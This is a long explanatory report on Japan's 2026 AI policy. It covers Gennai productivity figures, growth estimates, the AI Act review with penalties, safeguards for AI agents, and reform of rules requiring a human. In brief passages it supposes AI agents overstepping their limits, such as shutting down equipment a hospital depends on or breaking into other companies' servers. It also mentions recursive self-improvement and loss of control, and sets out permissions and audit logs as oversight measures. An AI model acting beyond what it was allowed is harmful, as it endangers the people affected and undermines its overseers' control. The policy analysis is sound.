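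Officials still finalise every answer and make the policy decisions. The agency said it would not delegate judgement to AI, News On Japan reports in *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads* (2026). It had 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries evaluating the tool and warned that the output could be false but convincing, according to AiSeek's *デジタル庁、約18万人向けに国会答弁作成支援AIの試作版を提供* ("Digital Agency Releases Prototype for Parliamentary Answers", 2026). Some of the time saved on drafting will go into checking, because it would be a serious problem if a minister repeated an invented precedent in parliament.

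### How much time Gennai saves

The agency surveyed Gennai's users in August and September and received 6,439 replies. Among people who used it at least once a week, 71.7% were satisfied and 54.4% felt it saved them an hour or more a week. The agency estimated the average saving at 1.83 hours a week, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports in *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足* ("71.7% of Gennai Users Satisfied", 2026). That saving is 4.6% of a 40-hour week.

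This estimate depends on people's judgments of how much time they saved, which may be inaccurate, and on who chose to reply. It also leaves out people who don't use the service. About 31% of respondents never or hardly ever used it, according to AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* ("71.7% of Respondents Satisfied with Gennai", 2026). If they saved no time, the average across all respondents was at most 1.26 hours a week, or about 3% of the working week.

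Officials reported using the time they saved to think problems through or do work they had never got round to. A few took longer than before, but felt they were aiming at a higher standard. Others complained of inaccurate answers, or worried that work would move from colleagues who couldn't use AI to those who could.

The survey also predates AI agents. It covered a service that mostly answered questions and drafted text, and an agent that can finish a whole task might save a good deal more.

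### From saved hours to growth

If an accountant who used to need ten hours to prepare a set of accounts now needs nine, her output per hour has risen by 11%. The effect on the economy depends on how she uses the spare hour.

If she spends the hour on another client's accounts, total output goes up. If she goes home early, she is better off but the economy produces no more than before. If her employer cuts staff instead, total output rises only when the people who leave find other productive work. Potential growth increases when someone uses the hour to produce something a customer wants.

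Japan has an advantage here because so many employers have vacancies they can't fill. The Cabinet Office's slides describe moving the labour that AI frees into occupations where shortages continue. But the evidence shown to the panel suggests that AI is saving time mainly in offices, while the government is most worried about shortages in care homes, road haulage and construction. An office worker who saves two hours a week can't use them to drive a lorry. Labour could move over a longer period, as companies hire fewer clerks and young people choose other jobs, but this would require training and probably better pay in the short-staffed industries.

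Savings in government are even harder to see in the growth figures. Statisticians generally value public services at what they cost to provide, because they aren't sold at market prices. If a ministry uses Gennai to write better answers with the same staff, measured output barely changes.

### The Cabinet Office's estimates

The Cabinet Office says robots, self-driving vehicles and AI together could cut labour time by 17.2% on average, equivalent to about 12 million workers, and raise labour productivity by 1.3% a year. It credits the 17.2% to a January 2025 report from Mizuho Research & Technologies, part of one of Japan's largest banking groups, but gives no source for the 1.3%.

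Neither figure is an estimate for AI alone, and neither comes with a date. Producing the same output in 17.2% less time means producing about 21% more per hour, which would take roughly 15 years at 1.3% a year. If the two estimates describe the same change, the Cabinet Office expects steady progress until about 2040.

The estimate that the same work could take 17.2% less time describes only what machines might be able to do. Growth also depends on whether employers buy them and whether anyone wants the extra output, which these figures don't establish.

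The slides also include a forecast that annual investment in data centres will triple, from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029. The increase of 0.8 trillion yen is about 1% of the 80 to 90 trillion that companies invest in Japan each year. That would help growth only a little, so if AI is to change Japan's growth rate, it will have to do so mainly by raising productivity.

### A worked example

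A rough calculation can show what the 1.3% would require:

hours saved across the economy = share of the economy where AI is useful × share of work there done by people who use it × share of their time it saves

The table applies this to three cases and spreads each gain over five years. The 4.6% is the Gennai estimate for weekly users. The other inputs are illustrative assumptions.

| Case | Share of economy | Share of work using AI | Time saved | Hours saved overall | Gain in output per hour, per year |
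|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tools in half the economy | 50% | 50% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| The same tools almost everywhere | 80% | 80% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Better tools almost everywhere | 80% | 80% | 10% | 6.4% | 1.3% |

To reach the Cabinet Office's figure within five years, AI would have to spread to most work in most industries and save its users about four hours a week, more than twice what Gennai's users reported. That is demanding, but not absurd given how fast agents are improving. Wide adoption matters about as much as better technology. If AI spread from half of the work in half of the economy to most work in most industries, the gain would be about two and a half times as large, even if the tools did not improve.

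In the earlier illustration, hours worked fell by 0.6% a year as the workforce shrank. Office tools used in half the economy would make up for about a third of that loss, and the same tools used almost everywhere would make up for roughly all of it. Only better tools would add much more than that and speed up growth. AI could therefore be "indispensable", in Takaichi's word, for years before it sped up growth.

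The example generously assumes that people turn every saved hour into output and that companies add equipment to match. Without the added equipment, roughly a third of the extra output disappears. Japan's record on such investment is discouraging. The communications ministry estimates that Japanese companies' investment in information technology, adjusted for prices, roughly tripled between 1995 and 2024, while American investment grew twentyfold.

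On the other hand, the calculation leaves out better quality and new products. If AI finds a useful drug that nobody would otherwise have found, counting the hours saved misses most of the benefit.

By the same method, using AI in the most short-staffed industries could add little to national growth. Health and welfare produced 7.1% of Japan's output in 2024, and construction produced 6.2%. If everyone in both industries used AI and saved a tenth of their time, output per hour across the country would rise by less than 0.3% a year for five years. The need for carers and builders is a better reason than growth to start with these industries, as the government planned to do.

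### Whether saved time becomes output

Doing one part of a job faster doesn't always increase the finished output by as much. For example, a software company's programmers could write twice as much code with AI while the company released only 20% more programs.

That could happen because writing code is only part of making software. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and fix what goes wrong, and when code gets written faster, work piles up at those other steps. Even the extra programs would add little to the economy if few customers wanted them. Takaichi's argument about investment has the same weakness.

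If only a fifth of the extra activity in Japan's offices reached the final product, as in this imaginary company, the 1.3% in the most optimistic case above would shrink to about 0.3%. A real bank or town hall might lose far less of it, but the Gennai survey measures hours saved, so it can't show how much is lost.

Most of the evidence from Japanese companies comes from managers' own reports. In spring 2025, PwC Japan's *生成AIに関する実態調査2025 春 5カ国比較* ("Generative AI Survey, Spring 2025", 2025) covered managers at companies with sales of at least 50 billion yen. Few saw results above their expectations, and the number with disappointing results had grown. A year later, *生成AIに関する実態調査2026 春 6カ国比較* ("Generative AI Survey, Spring 2026", 2026) found that use was spreading but that companies still struggled to turn it into results or to change their business. PwC sells advice on this problem, so it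 has an interest in finding one, but its findings are consistent with the communications ministry's figures, which show that few companies have rebuilt their processes.

An older survey suggests that the difficulty predates the latest models. Between January and March 2024, the economists Kazuyuki Motohashi and YoungGak Kim surveyed 5,000 companies, of which 650 (13%) replied. In *日本企業のAIとデータ活用の実態* ("AI and Data Use in Japanese Companies", 2024), they argue that a company needs skilled people and organisational changes before it can benefit from AI, and that many underinvest in both because they have no company-wide strategy.

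The communications ministry gives an encouraging example of a smaller business, Ainico Group, which works in property and nursing care. The company spent a year asking each of its ten divisions which problems AI might solve. Among other things, it built a system to plan the routes for driving care clients to and from its centres. It reported saving 2,247 hours a year in all, a little more than one full-time job. The ministry thinks it helped that the company already had a habit of writing down and improving its procedures. A company without that habit would have to develop it first, so a software subsidy alone wouldn't be enough.

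Akiko Murakami, who heads AISI and sits on the AI strategy panel, made a similar point on 26 October. She said that AI adoption and efficiency were means, not ends, and urged the government to redesign working procedures and regulations together so that AX would go beyond adoption and lead to growth.

### Too few workers or too many

Nearly everything the government has written about the action plan assumes that Japan is short of workers. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories questioned this assumption at the reform council's first meeting. He expected AI to outperform 95% of people at 95% of their tasks before long, and wanted institutions designed on that basis. He said Japan should also consider the possibility of having too many workers in the long run.

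The Cabinet Office's figures give his warning some support. If AI and robots took 15 years to save the equivalent of 12 million workers, they would free the equivalent of 800,000 workers a year. The working-age population outside Tokyo has been falling by about 500,000 a year. The comparison is crude, since it leaves out Tokyo and the decline may quicken. But it suggests that technology could free labour faster than the working-age population shrinks, unless people buy much more of what the economy produces.

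Matsuo told the same meeting that the central aim for 2030 should be to raise productivity sharply and make the economy grow even as the workforce declines. His hope and Kitano's worry are compatible, because both depend on AI doing much more of the work. Whether that leads to growth or unemployment depends on demand and on how easily people can change jobs. Both could happen at once, for example if one city had too many clerks while the next was short of carers.

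The government had not yet measured any of this when Takaichi gave her order. The Cabinet Office planned to run a study with the health ministry between October 2026 and March 2027. It would survey companies and workers, estimate how exposed each occupation was to AI, and analyse the effects on employment and wages. The action plan was due by the end of December, so ministers had to choose which industries to push towards AI while the study was at best half finished.

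## The review of AI safety rules, October to December 2026

While Akazawa's ministry looked for quick ways to bring AI into more workplaces, the Cabinet Office was working on penalties for companies that offer the most powerful AI. On 10 July, before she ordered the action plan, Takaichi said the government would review the AI Act "proactively" and strengthen AISI so that the state could evaluate advanced AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The action plan still had the earlier deadline, and in October Kihara left stronger AI governance until after the New Year. By the end of November, however, officials had the outline of a bill.

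### Why the AI Act looked too weak

Furukawa gave two reasons to review the law in his paper for the reform council's first meeting, Akinai reports. Cyberattacks using AI were becoming more complex and serious, and AI might start to improve itself rapidly. In "recursive self-improvement", AI systems do the research needed to build better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. A model's abilities could then change a lot between official reviews.

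The Cabinet Office also worried that an advanced model might do something nobody intended and put lives in serious danger. For example, an agent told to fix a fault in a power company's network might shut down equipment that a hospital depends on. The working group on AI law, which the Cabinet Office placed under the AI strategy panel, was to consider both this danger and deliberate misuse, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

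The AI Act gives officials little power over any of these dangers. Some companies did not cooperate when officials made inquiries under Article 16, according to a Nihon Jiji Shimbun report on the working group's outline of 18 November. Article 16 covers studying harm and giving guidance. Officials did not identify the companies or the inquiries.

Members of the group found other gaps, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* ("AI Act Review Considers Safety Duty and Orders Backed by Penalties", Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). Article 16 is written for cases in which someone has already been harmed, so it is unclear whether officials can ask for a report when harm is only likely. Industry laws mostly govern how a product is used. A hospital has to follow medical law when it uses diagnostic software, but no industry law covers a developer still experimenting with a model in its own laboratory.

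### Measuring how fast AI is improving

Furukawa's paper put the length of task that AI agents can complete four times out of five at about three hours in 2026.

Researchers produce such figures by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, many of them in software, and then having an AI agent attempt the same tasks. The agent succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, and the researchers fit a curve to the results. A simple version is:

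chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% length is the value of t at which the curve passes through 0.8. If b is 1, the 80% length is a quarter of h, so an agent that completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time would complete twelve-hour tasks half the time. Three hours is the time a person would need, and the agent itself may need only minutes.

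Researchers need tasks with results they can clearly mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of what care managers and civil servants do.

A single value for the whole of 2026 is also imprecise. If the length doubles every seven months, as in the paper, it more than triples in a year, so a measurement from January would have been badly out of date when ministers met in October. The government plans to settle its next round of AI policy in June 2027. Starting from three hours in October 2026, agents would reach about six and a half hours by then, or about nine hours if the length doubled every five months. A law that set a fixed level of performance could be obsolete soon after it took effect.

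An 80% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work. If an agent does five such tasks in a row, and success on one doesn't affect the next, it gets all five right only about a third of the time.

### Six safeguards for AI agents

Furukawa's paper proposed securing the whole system in which an agent works, because checking the model alone would not be enough. It listed six elements, which the table applies to an imaginary agent that handles applications for a city's childcare allowance.

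| Safeguard | What it does | In the childcare example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution environment ("harness") | Connects the model to its tools and runs its steps | The agent can open the application system but not the public internet |
| Identity | Shows which agent is acting | The city's database can tell the agent from a clerk |
| Guardrails | Keep the agent within set limits | The system blocks a payment ten times the normal amount |
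| Permissions | Set what people delegate to the agent, and how far | The agent drafts a decision and a clerk approves it |
| Evaluation | Tests the agent's ability and safety | Staff try the agent on old cases before using it on new ones |
| Audit log | Records what the agent did | After a wrong refusal, staff can find the document the agent misread |

The safeguards depend on one another. A log is of little use if it can't show which agent acted, and requiring a clerk's approval does little if the agent can also make payments by another route. Tight permissions and a closed environment are especially valuable against behaviour nobody foresaw, because they limit the damage an agent can do.

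Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a member of both the AI strategy panel and the working group, wanted more. At the panel's October meeting he listed seven requirements for using AI in important work, including backup systems and recovery after a failure. He warned that a company that builds its system from several outside services can't check what happens inside each of them. He proposed managing everything on one platform, from data storage to monitoring. ABEJA's business gives him an interest in that proposal, but the problem is real. A small care provider that subscribes to an agent may be able to set some permissions, but will have to trust the seller for most of the rest.

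The six safeguards were only proposals in a discussion paper, although the government already had safety rules for agents in Gennai. The nearest equivalent for private companies is the AI business guidelines, which are voluntary. The communications ministry, which issues them jointly with the economy ministry, began updating them on 30 October. Its draft would set out separate measures for developers, providers and users of agents and physical AI, such as giving a system as few permissions as possible and stopping it when something goes wrong. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports in *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* ("Updated AI Business Guidelines Due Next March", 2026) that the new version was due in March 2027.

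Another expert group was revising the guidelines' list of AI risks. It met three times between August and 26 October, and officials withheld their own papers each time, according to the Nihon Jiji Shimbun article *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* ("AI Risk Group Reaches Draft Classification After Three Meetings", 2026). Withholding these papers is a poor way to write guidance that depends on companies choosing to follow it.

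### The working group on AI law

The working group first met on 28 October. George Shishido, the legal scholar on the reform council, chairs it. The other members are Okada; Naoto Ikegai of Hitotsubashi University; Naoaki Okazaki of the Institute of Science Tokyo; the lawyers Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura; and Miho Naganuma, who works on international digital strategy for Keidanren.

Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the group that it was no longer enough to debate only whether regulation should be stricter or looser. Some members thought it might be time to require certain disclosures by law, and the group discussed emergency orders and immediate punishment where public safety was at stake. Others feared that companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether a new law covered them. Members also warned against using the AI Act for problems that privacy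 law or industry laws could handle.

At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials proposed keeping the law narrow by applying new binding rules only when the AI exceeds a certain level of performance and the risk is on a specified list. For example, the new rules would apply if a powerful model helped someone attack a water supply, but not if it spread a false rumour about a restaurant, which existing law on defamation would cover.

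That day the group also heard from six companies: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office did not publish the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI.

Anthropic's Japanese arm said voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient". It supported government oversight and clear rules for developers of the most advanced models, including binding duties to report serious incidents and to publish or submit risk reports every six months. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a model's release. It wanted to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had done serious damage in Japan.

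These positions differ most on when officials would learn about dangers. Under Google's approach, they would learn about many of them only after an accident. Regular risk reports could warn them earlier, although companies would still be describing their own products.

SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models, asked for limits on what companies must report, so that they would not have to disclose trade secrets unnecessarily. It also wanted the same rules to apply wherever a provider or its servers are located. It argued that otherwise companies that took precautions in Japan would bear costs that their foreign rivals avoided.

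### The outline of a bill

Officials wrote in the outline of 18 November that regulating AI development and use as such was "not appropriate". They proposed a law that would include a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, official recommendations and orders, penalties, and a larger role for AISI.

The penalties are "indirect", meaning that a company would be punished for disobeying an order rather than for having weak safeguards. If officials judged its safeguards inadequate, they would first recommend improvements, and they could issue an order if the company ignored the recommendation. A company could also face a penalty for failing to make a required report.

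This gives companies a fair chance to correct mistakes in a field where nobody knows exactly which safeguards work. It also means a company whose careless release enabled a serious attack might pay nothing under this law, provided it reported the attack and then followed officials' instructions. Victims would have to rely on other laws.

The working group outlined the draft bill on 27 November, and the government aimed to finish it early and submit it to parliament, according to a Jiji Press report in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). Under the safety duty, companies would have to, for example, make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers when no one intended it to, according to Kyodo News, relayed by the Chinese site IT Home in *日本拟修改人工智能法* ("Japan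 Plans to Amend AI Law", 2026). The penalties would not apply to people who merely use AI.

Officials had not decided which models the law would cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10^25 calculations, while California and other American states set the threshold at 10^26. The amount of computing is easy to define, but developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less. Working-group members therefore suggested also testing what models can do. Such tests would measure danger more directly, but a company might not know whether the law covered its model until someone had tested it.

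*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen, on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year, but neither the Jiji Press nor the Kyodo account includes these figures. If the reported fine is correct, the maximum is about $628,000, compared with $1 million under the American state laws and 3% of worldwide sales or 15 million euros in the EU. A large AI company would hardly notice such a sum, but it might worry more about an order that embarrassed it in front of Japanese customers, or the threat of prison for a manager.

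The outline addresses some of the government's original concerns better than others. It covers a popular chatbot that helps with cyberattacks. Models with publicly available weights, which anyone can download and run, are harder to cover because there may be no service provider for the government to give orders to. Self-improvement is harder still, because officials aimed the rules at companies whose AI services have a certain level of use in Japan, and a model that speeds up research inside a foreign laboratory may have no Japanese users.

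### Shishido's proposal and the plans for AISI

Shishido had addressed this problem in his paper for the reform council on 22 October, six days before he began chairing the working group. He wanted the government to prepare for the possibility that self-improving AI would destabilise society. Under his proposal, officials would collect information at home and abroad, including reports from developers, some of them required by law. They would then assess the situation and quickly tell the public what they had found.

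This resembles a weather agency, which gathers readings from many places, judges whether a storm is coming and issues a warning, but does not control the weather. For AI, the useful readings might include how much of a developer's research its own models now do, or a sudden jump in a model's ability to find security flaws. Companies may see little reason to share such facts voluntarily, so a legal duty to report is very important to the proposal.

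Officials included part of Shishido's idea in the outline. They wrote that the government must be able to get information from companies quickly when serious harm has happened or is likely. They adopted less of his idea for periods when nothing has gone wrong but AI abilities are rising fast. If the duty were limited to serious incidents, the government would miss the early signs he wanted it to watch for.

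AISI is the obvious body to make these assessments because it belongs to a public agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and already evaluates AI models. Furukawa's paper noted that government bodies in other major countries continuously assess what advanced AI can do, and suggested that Japan consider doing the same. In the working group's outline, officials put a larger role for AISI in the law itself but did not specify how much larger.

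The most important detail left open is AISI's access to models. If AISI has to rely on companies' reports, it can check whether they are consistent but may not notice what is missing. It would learn more by testing models directly, especially before release, but it would need expert staff, computing power and either the developer's consent or a legal right to demand access. Anthropic proposed that one evaluation and one report should count in several countries. This could save Japan effort, as long as AISI had enough expertise to recognise a weak evaluation from abroad.

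### Foreign companies and international cooperation

Three of the six companies the group heard from are American: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Jiji Press believes officials mainly had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind when they drafted the outline. Officials wrote that the law should "naturally" cover foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan. It would be harder to enforce against a company that offers a model only over the internet than against one with an office in Tokyo, which has staff and customers to protect. The online-only company could ignore an order, and blocking its service would hurt the Japanese businesses that had come to depend on it.

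On 9 November, Takaichi took part online in a meeting on AI security at the invitation of the French government. She described cyberattacks and loss of control over AI as new security challenges that cross borders, Jiji Press reports in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She called for international cooperation and for more discussion of how to support innovation while dealing with risks. She also repeated Japan's wish to host an AI summit soon, and said her government was reviewing the AI Act.

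Furukawa said the next day that Japan would use AISI's expertise to work more closely with other countries on assessing risks and sharing information. Such cooperation could bring results sooner than a treaty, because safety institutes can exchange test data without a common law. It would not help Japan much with a company that refused to cooperate with anyone.

### Promotion before regulation

Furukawa's paper gives a reason for promoting AI first and settling governance later. It favours learning about risks through trials and updating the rules as evidence comes in, rather than imposing uniform restrictions in advance. Working-group members who feared that unclear duties would discourage companies were similarly concerned about legislating too quickly.

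The bill is for a handful of powerful AI providers, while the action plan is mainly for small businesses and industries that can't find workers. Officials advised caution about placing the same duties on companies that only build another developer's model into their services. Making a care provider wait for the bill before using AI would do little to protect its clients from mistakes in their records.

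Some speakers at the reform council's first meeting asked for rules that would make AI adoption safer, but none is on record as asking ministers to delay promotion until the safety rules were ready. Governor Muraoka wanted national standards for AI agents. Mayor Sato wanted to know which personal data his staff could use in each of the three separate networks that local governments maintain for security. He said that after a series of data leaks, residents had a vague fear that the costs and risks of security were too great. Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University thought Japan's mix of voluntary guidelines and existing laws had won international attention, but proposed checking whether the laws on medicine, transport and workplace safety still worked for autonomous AI.

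Their requests suggest a better argument against promoting AI first than the lack of a finished bill. If thousands of businesses buy agents first, they will set up permissions and records in their own ways, and changing them later will cost money. Wider use also means that more people are affected when a popular service fails. The government could reduce these problems by attaching a few basic conditions to its support, such as human approval for important decisions and a record of what the agent did.

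Work on rules for the most dangerous systems moved faster than Kihara had suggested. Kyodo News, relayed by IT Home, reported on 11 November that the government planned to publish an overall plan for the legal changes by the end of the year. The outline of the bill was ready ten days before the reform council drew up the action plan. The guidance for ordinary businesses was further behind. A haulage company that started using an agent in January 2027 would have to decide what to let it do without the updated guidelines, which would come out about two months later.

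## Laws that require a human: the reform principles and the review of existing rules

Many rules in Japanese law limit the use of AI without mentioning it. Some reserve a task for licensed professionals, such as lawyers or tax accountants. Others require an inspector to look at something in person, or a manager to stay on the premises. Most of these rules exist to make sure that somebody competent does the work, and when officials wrote them, only a person could do it.

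In property sales, for example, a licensed broker has to explain the important facts about the property to the buyer before the contract. An AI voice may read the explanation aloud, but the broker must still be present, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports. The estate agency then pays for both the AI and the broker's time, so it has little reason to buy the AI. The government intends to clarify when the broker does not need to be present.

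In the second half of October, the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency and the economy ministry asked the public which rules were hindering AI. They received 274 submissions from companies, local governments, universities and individuals. The Cabinet Office presented the results on 27 November to the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, which advises the prime minister on changing regulations. The table uses the count from *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始* ("Regulatory Reform Council Begins Work in Five Groups", Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026).

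| Obstacle | Submissions |
|---|---|
| No standard for using AI lawfully | 74 |
| Rules that don't anticipate AI | 64 |
| Fear of breaking a rule | 42 |
| Private-sector rules | 22 |
| Excessive burden | 17 |
| Limits on what AI may do | 7 |
| Outright ban | 5 |
| Other or no answer | 43 |

Fewer than 2% of the submissions concerned an outright ban, while more than 40% were about missing standards or fear of breaking a rule. Some people asked, for instance, under what safety conditions a robot could move around an area with a risk of explosion. Officials can solve many such problems by explaining the law, which is much quicker than changing it. But the number of submissions about a problem is a poor guide to its economic importance, because a single ban can keep AI out of a whole industry.

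### The draft principles

The purpose of the reform principles is to give every ministry the same approach to these rules. Furukawa's October draft, which Akinai describes, had five pillars:

1. **Updating work, regulations and systems on the premise of AI.** Ministries would look together for rules that "unreasonably" require a human action or a paper document.
2. **Responsible agile governance.** Besides learning about risks through trials, officials would in principle allow any trial that collects data for developing AI, provided it was safe.
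3. **Data and shared systems that AI can use.**
4. **Strategic autonomy.** Japan would develop its own AI and avoid relying too heavily on one country or company for basic functions.
5. **Closer cooperation between government and business**, with a stronger organisation to carry out the reforms.

The pillar on data responds to the problem of government documents that AI can't easily use. Mayor Sato of Yamagata told the reform council that the national government publishes many of its notices and instructions to local governments as PDFs, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. He wanted help converting such documents into a form that AI can use. An AI system that can't reliably read the current instructions will give clerks bad advice, even if the model is good.

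Officials had revised the draft by 24 November, when the reform panel first met. Its five headings were now redesign on the premise of AI, human leadership, quick improvement, a focus on users and inclusion, and strategic autonomy and plurality. Human leadership and inclusion had in effect replaced the pillars on data and on cooperation with business.

The test for using AI had also become clearer. Furukawa's October draft favoured advanced technology that was "significant" compared with what people do, a vague standard. The November draft makes using a technology the default once someone has confirmed that it is at least as accurate or safe as people. Services should tell users that AI is involved and let them ask for a person or for redress when they need to. People who can't use AI, or don't want to, should still receive the services they need.

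Applying this test requires knowing how often people make mistakes, and few offices keep such records. An AI system could also pass the test and still discriminate. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 3% of applications for a benefit, with the errors scattered among all applicants, while an AI system wrongly refuses 2%, but most of its errors concern people with foreign names. Fulfilling the promise of inclusion also costs money, since a town hall saves less if it keeps a staffed counter for people who avoid AI.

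### The principles on 7 December

In the text from the Prime Minister's Office, Kihara told Furukawa to "formulate" the principles by the end of the year. The interim report of 7 December contains a plan to formulate them, according to *Japan Govt to Draw Up AI, Digital Reform Principles* (Jiji Press, 2026). The article also mentions measures that ministries are to base on the "planned" principles.

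On this account, the reform council had not finished the principles when it issued its interim report. The delay may be trivial, because officials had a fairly detailed draft two weeks earlier and the government still had until 31 December. But it means the council gave ministries work based on the principles before their wording was final.

The council called for redesigning rules and systems for AI while having people make final decisions and bear final responsibility. The principle on responsibility is easier to apply than the one on decisions. An AI system has no money or legal duties, so anyone who suffers harm needs a person or company to hold to account.

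It is harder to decide what counts as a human decision. Suppose an AI system checks 10,000 photographs of a bridge and flags 40 that may show cracks. If an engineer has to look at all 10,000, the AI saves her hardly any time. If she looks only at the 40, she makes the final decision on those, but the AI has in practice decided that the other 9,960 are fine. She could also choose the system, set how sensitive it should be and check a random sample of the photographs it passed. Officials could call any of these a final human decision, but they differ greatly in cost and risk.

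A general requirement for a human decision is also in some tension with the default in favour of accurate AI. If a system is better than people at a task, a person who overrules it will often make the result worse. People may still be better at noticing an unusual case, and a citizen can ask an official for reasons. Those are reasons to involve people where they help, but the general requirement doesn't identify where that is. Without more detail, a ministry could cite the same sentence to keep or drop almost any existing rule.

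### More than 16,000 rules

The reform council also decided that the government would examine more than 16,000 regulations and ordinances to see whether AI could do tasks that now require a person to be present or to check something by eye. The government plans to present a policy for the review by March 2027, Jiji reports.

Japan has already reviewed many of its rules once. The government calls a rule "analogue" if it prescribes a physical way of doing something, such as a visual inspection or a full-time manager on site. Officials told the reform panel that ministries had completed about 99% of the necessary changes to national rules. The Digital Agency still included analogue rules in its June 2026 list of requests to ministries, *各府省庁AX/DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* ("Requests to Ministries for Greater Results from AX and DX", 2026).

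Even if a ministry successfully modernised a rule in the earlier round, it may have to change the rule again under the new review. For example, a rule that once required an inspector to climb a ladder may now let her watch a drone's video from her desk. This saves the journey but still takes her time, and AI could watch the video too.

To show how much time this could save, officials told the panel about a city that used satellite images and AI to check how much land farmers had planted with crops. The work took about 40 people instead of 300, and about 320 hours instead of 2,100. The 1,780 hours saved are roughly a year of full-time work for one person, spread over hundreds of people who had each spent about a day on the task. The example is convincing because crops are visible from above and someone can visit a doubtful field. The method is much less suitable for checking whether a care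 home treats its residents properly.

The officials wanted to go beyond visual checks. Some procedures require a new approval every time a product's performance changes, which is awkward for software that improves every few weeks. Some public contracts pay according to the labour a job takes, so a contractor that uses AI to finish in half the time may be paid half as much. This gives contractors a good reason not to use AI.

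The government has to produce only a policy for the review by March. Judging all 16,000 rules between 7 December and the end of March would mean getting through about 1,000 a week, so ministries will more likely sort them into types and start with those where AI is already reliable. A ministry can change a notice or an order by itself, but changing an act requires a vote in parliament, so the sequence will also depend on which kind of text contains each requirement.

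Local rules could take even longer to change. Only 34% of local governments had begun to revise their own analogue rules, and 58% of towns and villages had not decided when to do so, according to a headline that Nihon Jiji Shimbun cites. "Ordinances" in Jiji's English could mean local laws or orders issued by national ministries. If it means local laws, the national government can't simply rewrite them, because local assemblies pass them.

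### Licensed work

The reform panel has 12 members, including legal scholars, lawyers and heads of AI companies. Shishido, Maruyama and three others also sit on the reform council. Officials from the Justice Ministry, the Consumer Affairs Agency and the economy ministry attend as observers. At the first meeting, officials asked the panel to consider what AI may do in work that the law reserves for qualified people.

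The officials divided such work into seven functions: writing documents, making assessments, certifying and auditing, giving advice, representing clients, supervising, and physical work. AI on a screen can help with the first five or take them over, but supervision and physical work also require equipment such as cameras or robots. The officials accepted that AI might be able to replace people, but said "easy" replacement was unacceptable because licensing protects people's lives, their property and their trust in institutions.

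Their proposed approach depends on who is using the AI and what it is for.

| Kind of AI | A qualified professional uses it | A member of the public uses it |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Usually no problem, and encouraged as an aid | Possible breach if it in effect replaces licensed work |
| AI designed for licensed work | Usually no problem, and encouraged as an aid | Probable breach if replacing a professional is the core of the service |
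| AI for work on site | Ministries review rules on permanent presence where necessary; robots must be safe | Few cases expected at present |

A tax accountant can therefore draft a client's return with AI, but an unqualified company that sells the public an "AI tax accountant" faces legal trouble. The law is less clear about a general chatbot that answers a question about inheritance tax. Its provider can't always avoid responsibility by saying that the user did everything, because the law may treat the user's actions as the provider's own, depending on how the service was designed. Companies have asked the government to clarify which services are legal, and officials promised to do so as concretely as possible.

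They have a model in guidance that the Justice Ministry issued on 21 August 2026 on article 72 of the Attorney Act. Article 72 bars anyone who isn't a lawyer from handling legal cases as a business for payment, for instance by giving legal opinions or representing people. Violations carry up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 3 million yen, so companies have reason to be cautious when the boundary is vague. The ministry had published its views on AI contract tools in August 2023, but generative AI then led to many new services and questions.

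The 2026 guidance covers services for businesses. The ministry's test is whether the company designed its service for use in cases with *jikensei*, roughly meaning a legal dispute that has come into the open or is almost unavoidable. A service is generally lawful if it wasn't designed for such disputes, has no special functions for them and includes safeguards against misuse. It can then help with legal research, drafting and reviewing documents, staff training and investigating whistleblower reports. A service that produces court filings or settlement agreements will generally come under the ban. The ministry also told companies not to suggest in advertising that their AI can replace a lawyer's judgement.

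Judging a product by its design is practical because a company can check the design before selling the product, but can't know in advance what every customer will do. The weakness is that the same function can serve both purposes. A tool that drafts a polite reminder about an unpaid bill can draft a threat to sue if its instructions change slightly, and the company's safeguards have to detect the difference. The guidance is also only the ministry's interpretation, and a court could interpret article 72 differently.

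On 28 October the Japan Innovation Party (Ishin) asked the government to write similar guidance by the end of the year for tax accountants, judicial scriveners, administrative scriveners, labour and social security consultants, and patent attorneys. Judicial scriveners handle work such as property registration, and administrative scriveners prepare applications to public offices. The reform panel's papers included the proposal. The expert members of another government council on economic and fiscal policy raised the same issue the next day.

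The guidance will not fit these professions well. Most tax returns involve no dispute, so a dispute test would open nearly all of a tax accountant's work to AI companies. Article 72 applies only to paid work, but the law on tax accountants bars people without a licence from regularly preparing other people's tax returns even for free. Officials would need a different test for tax work, perhaps one that separates arithmetic from choices that depend on judgement, and another for patent work.

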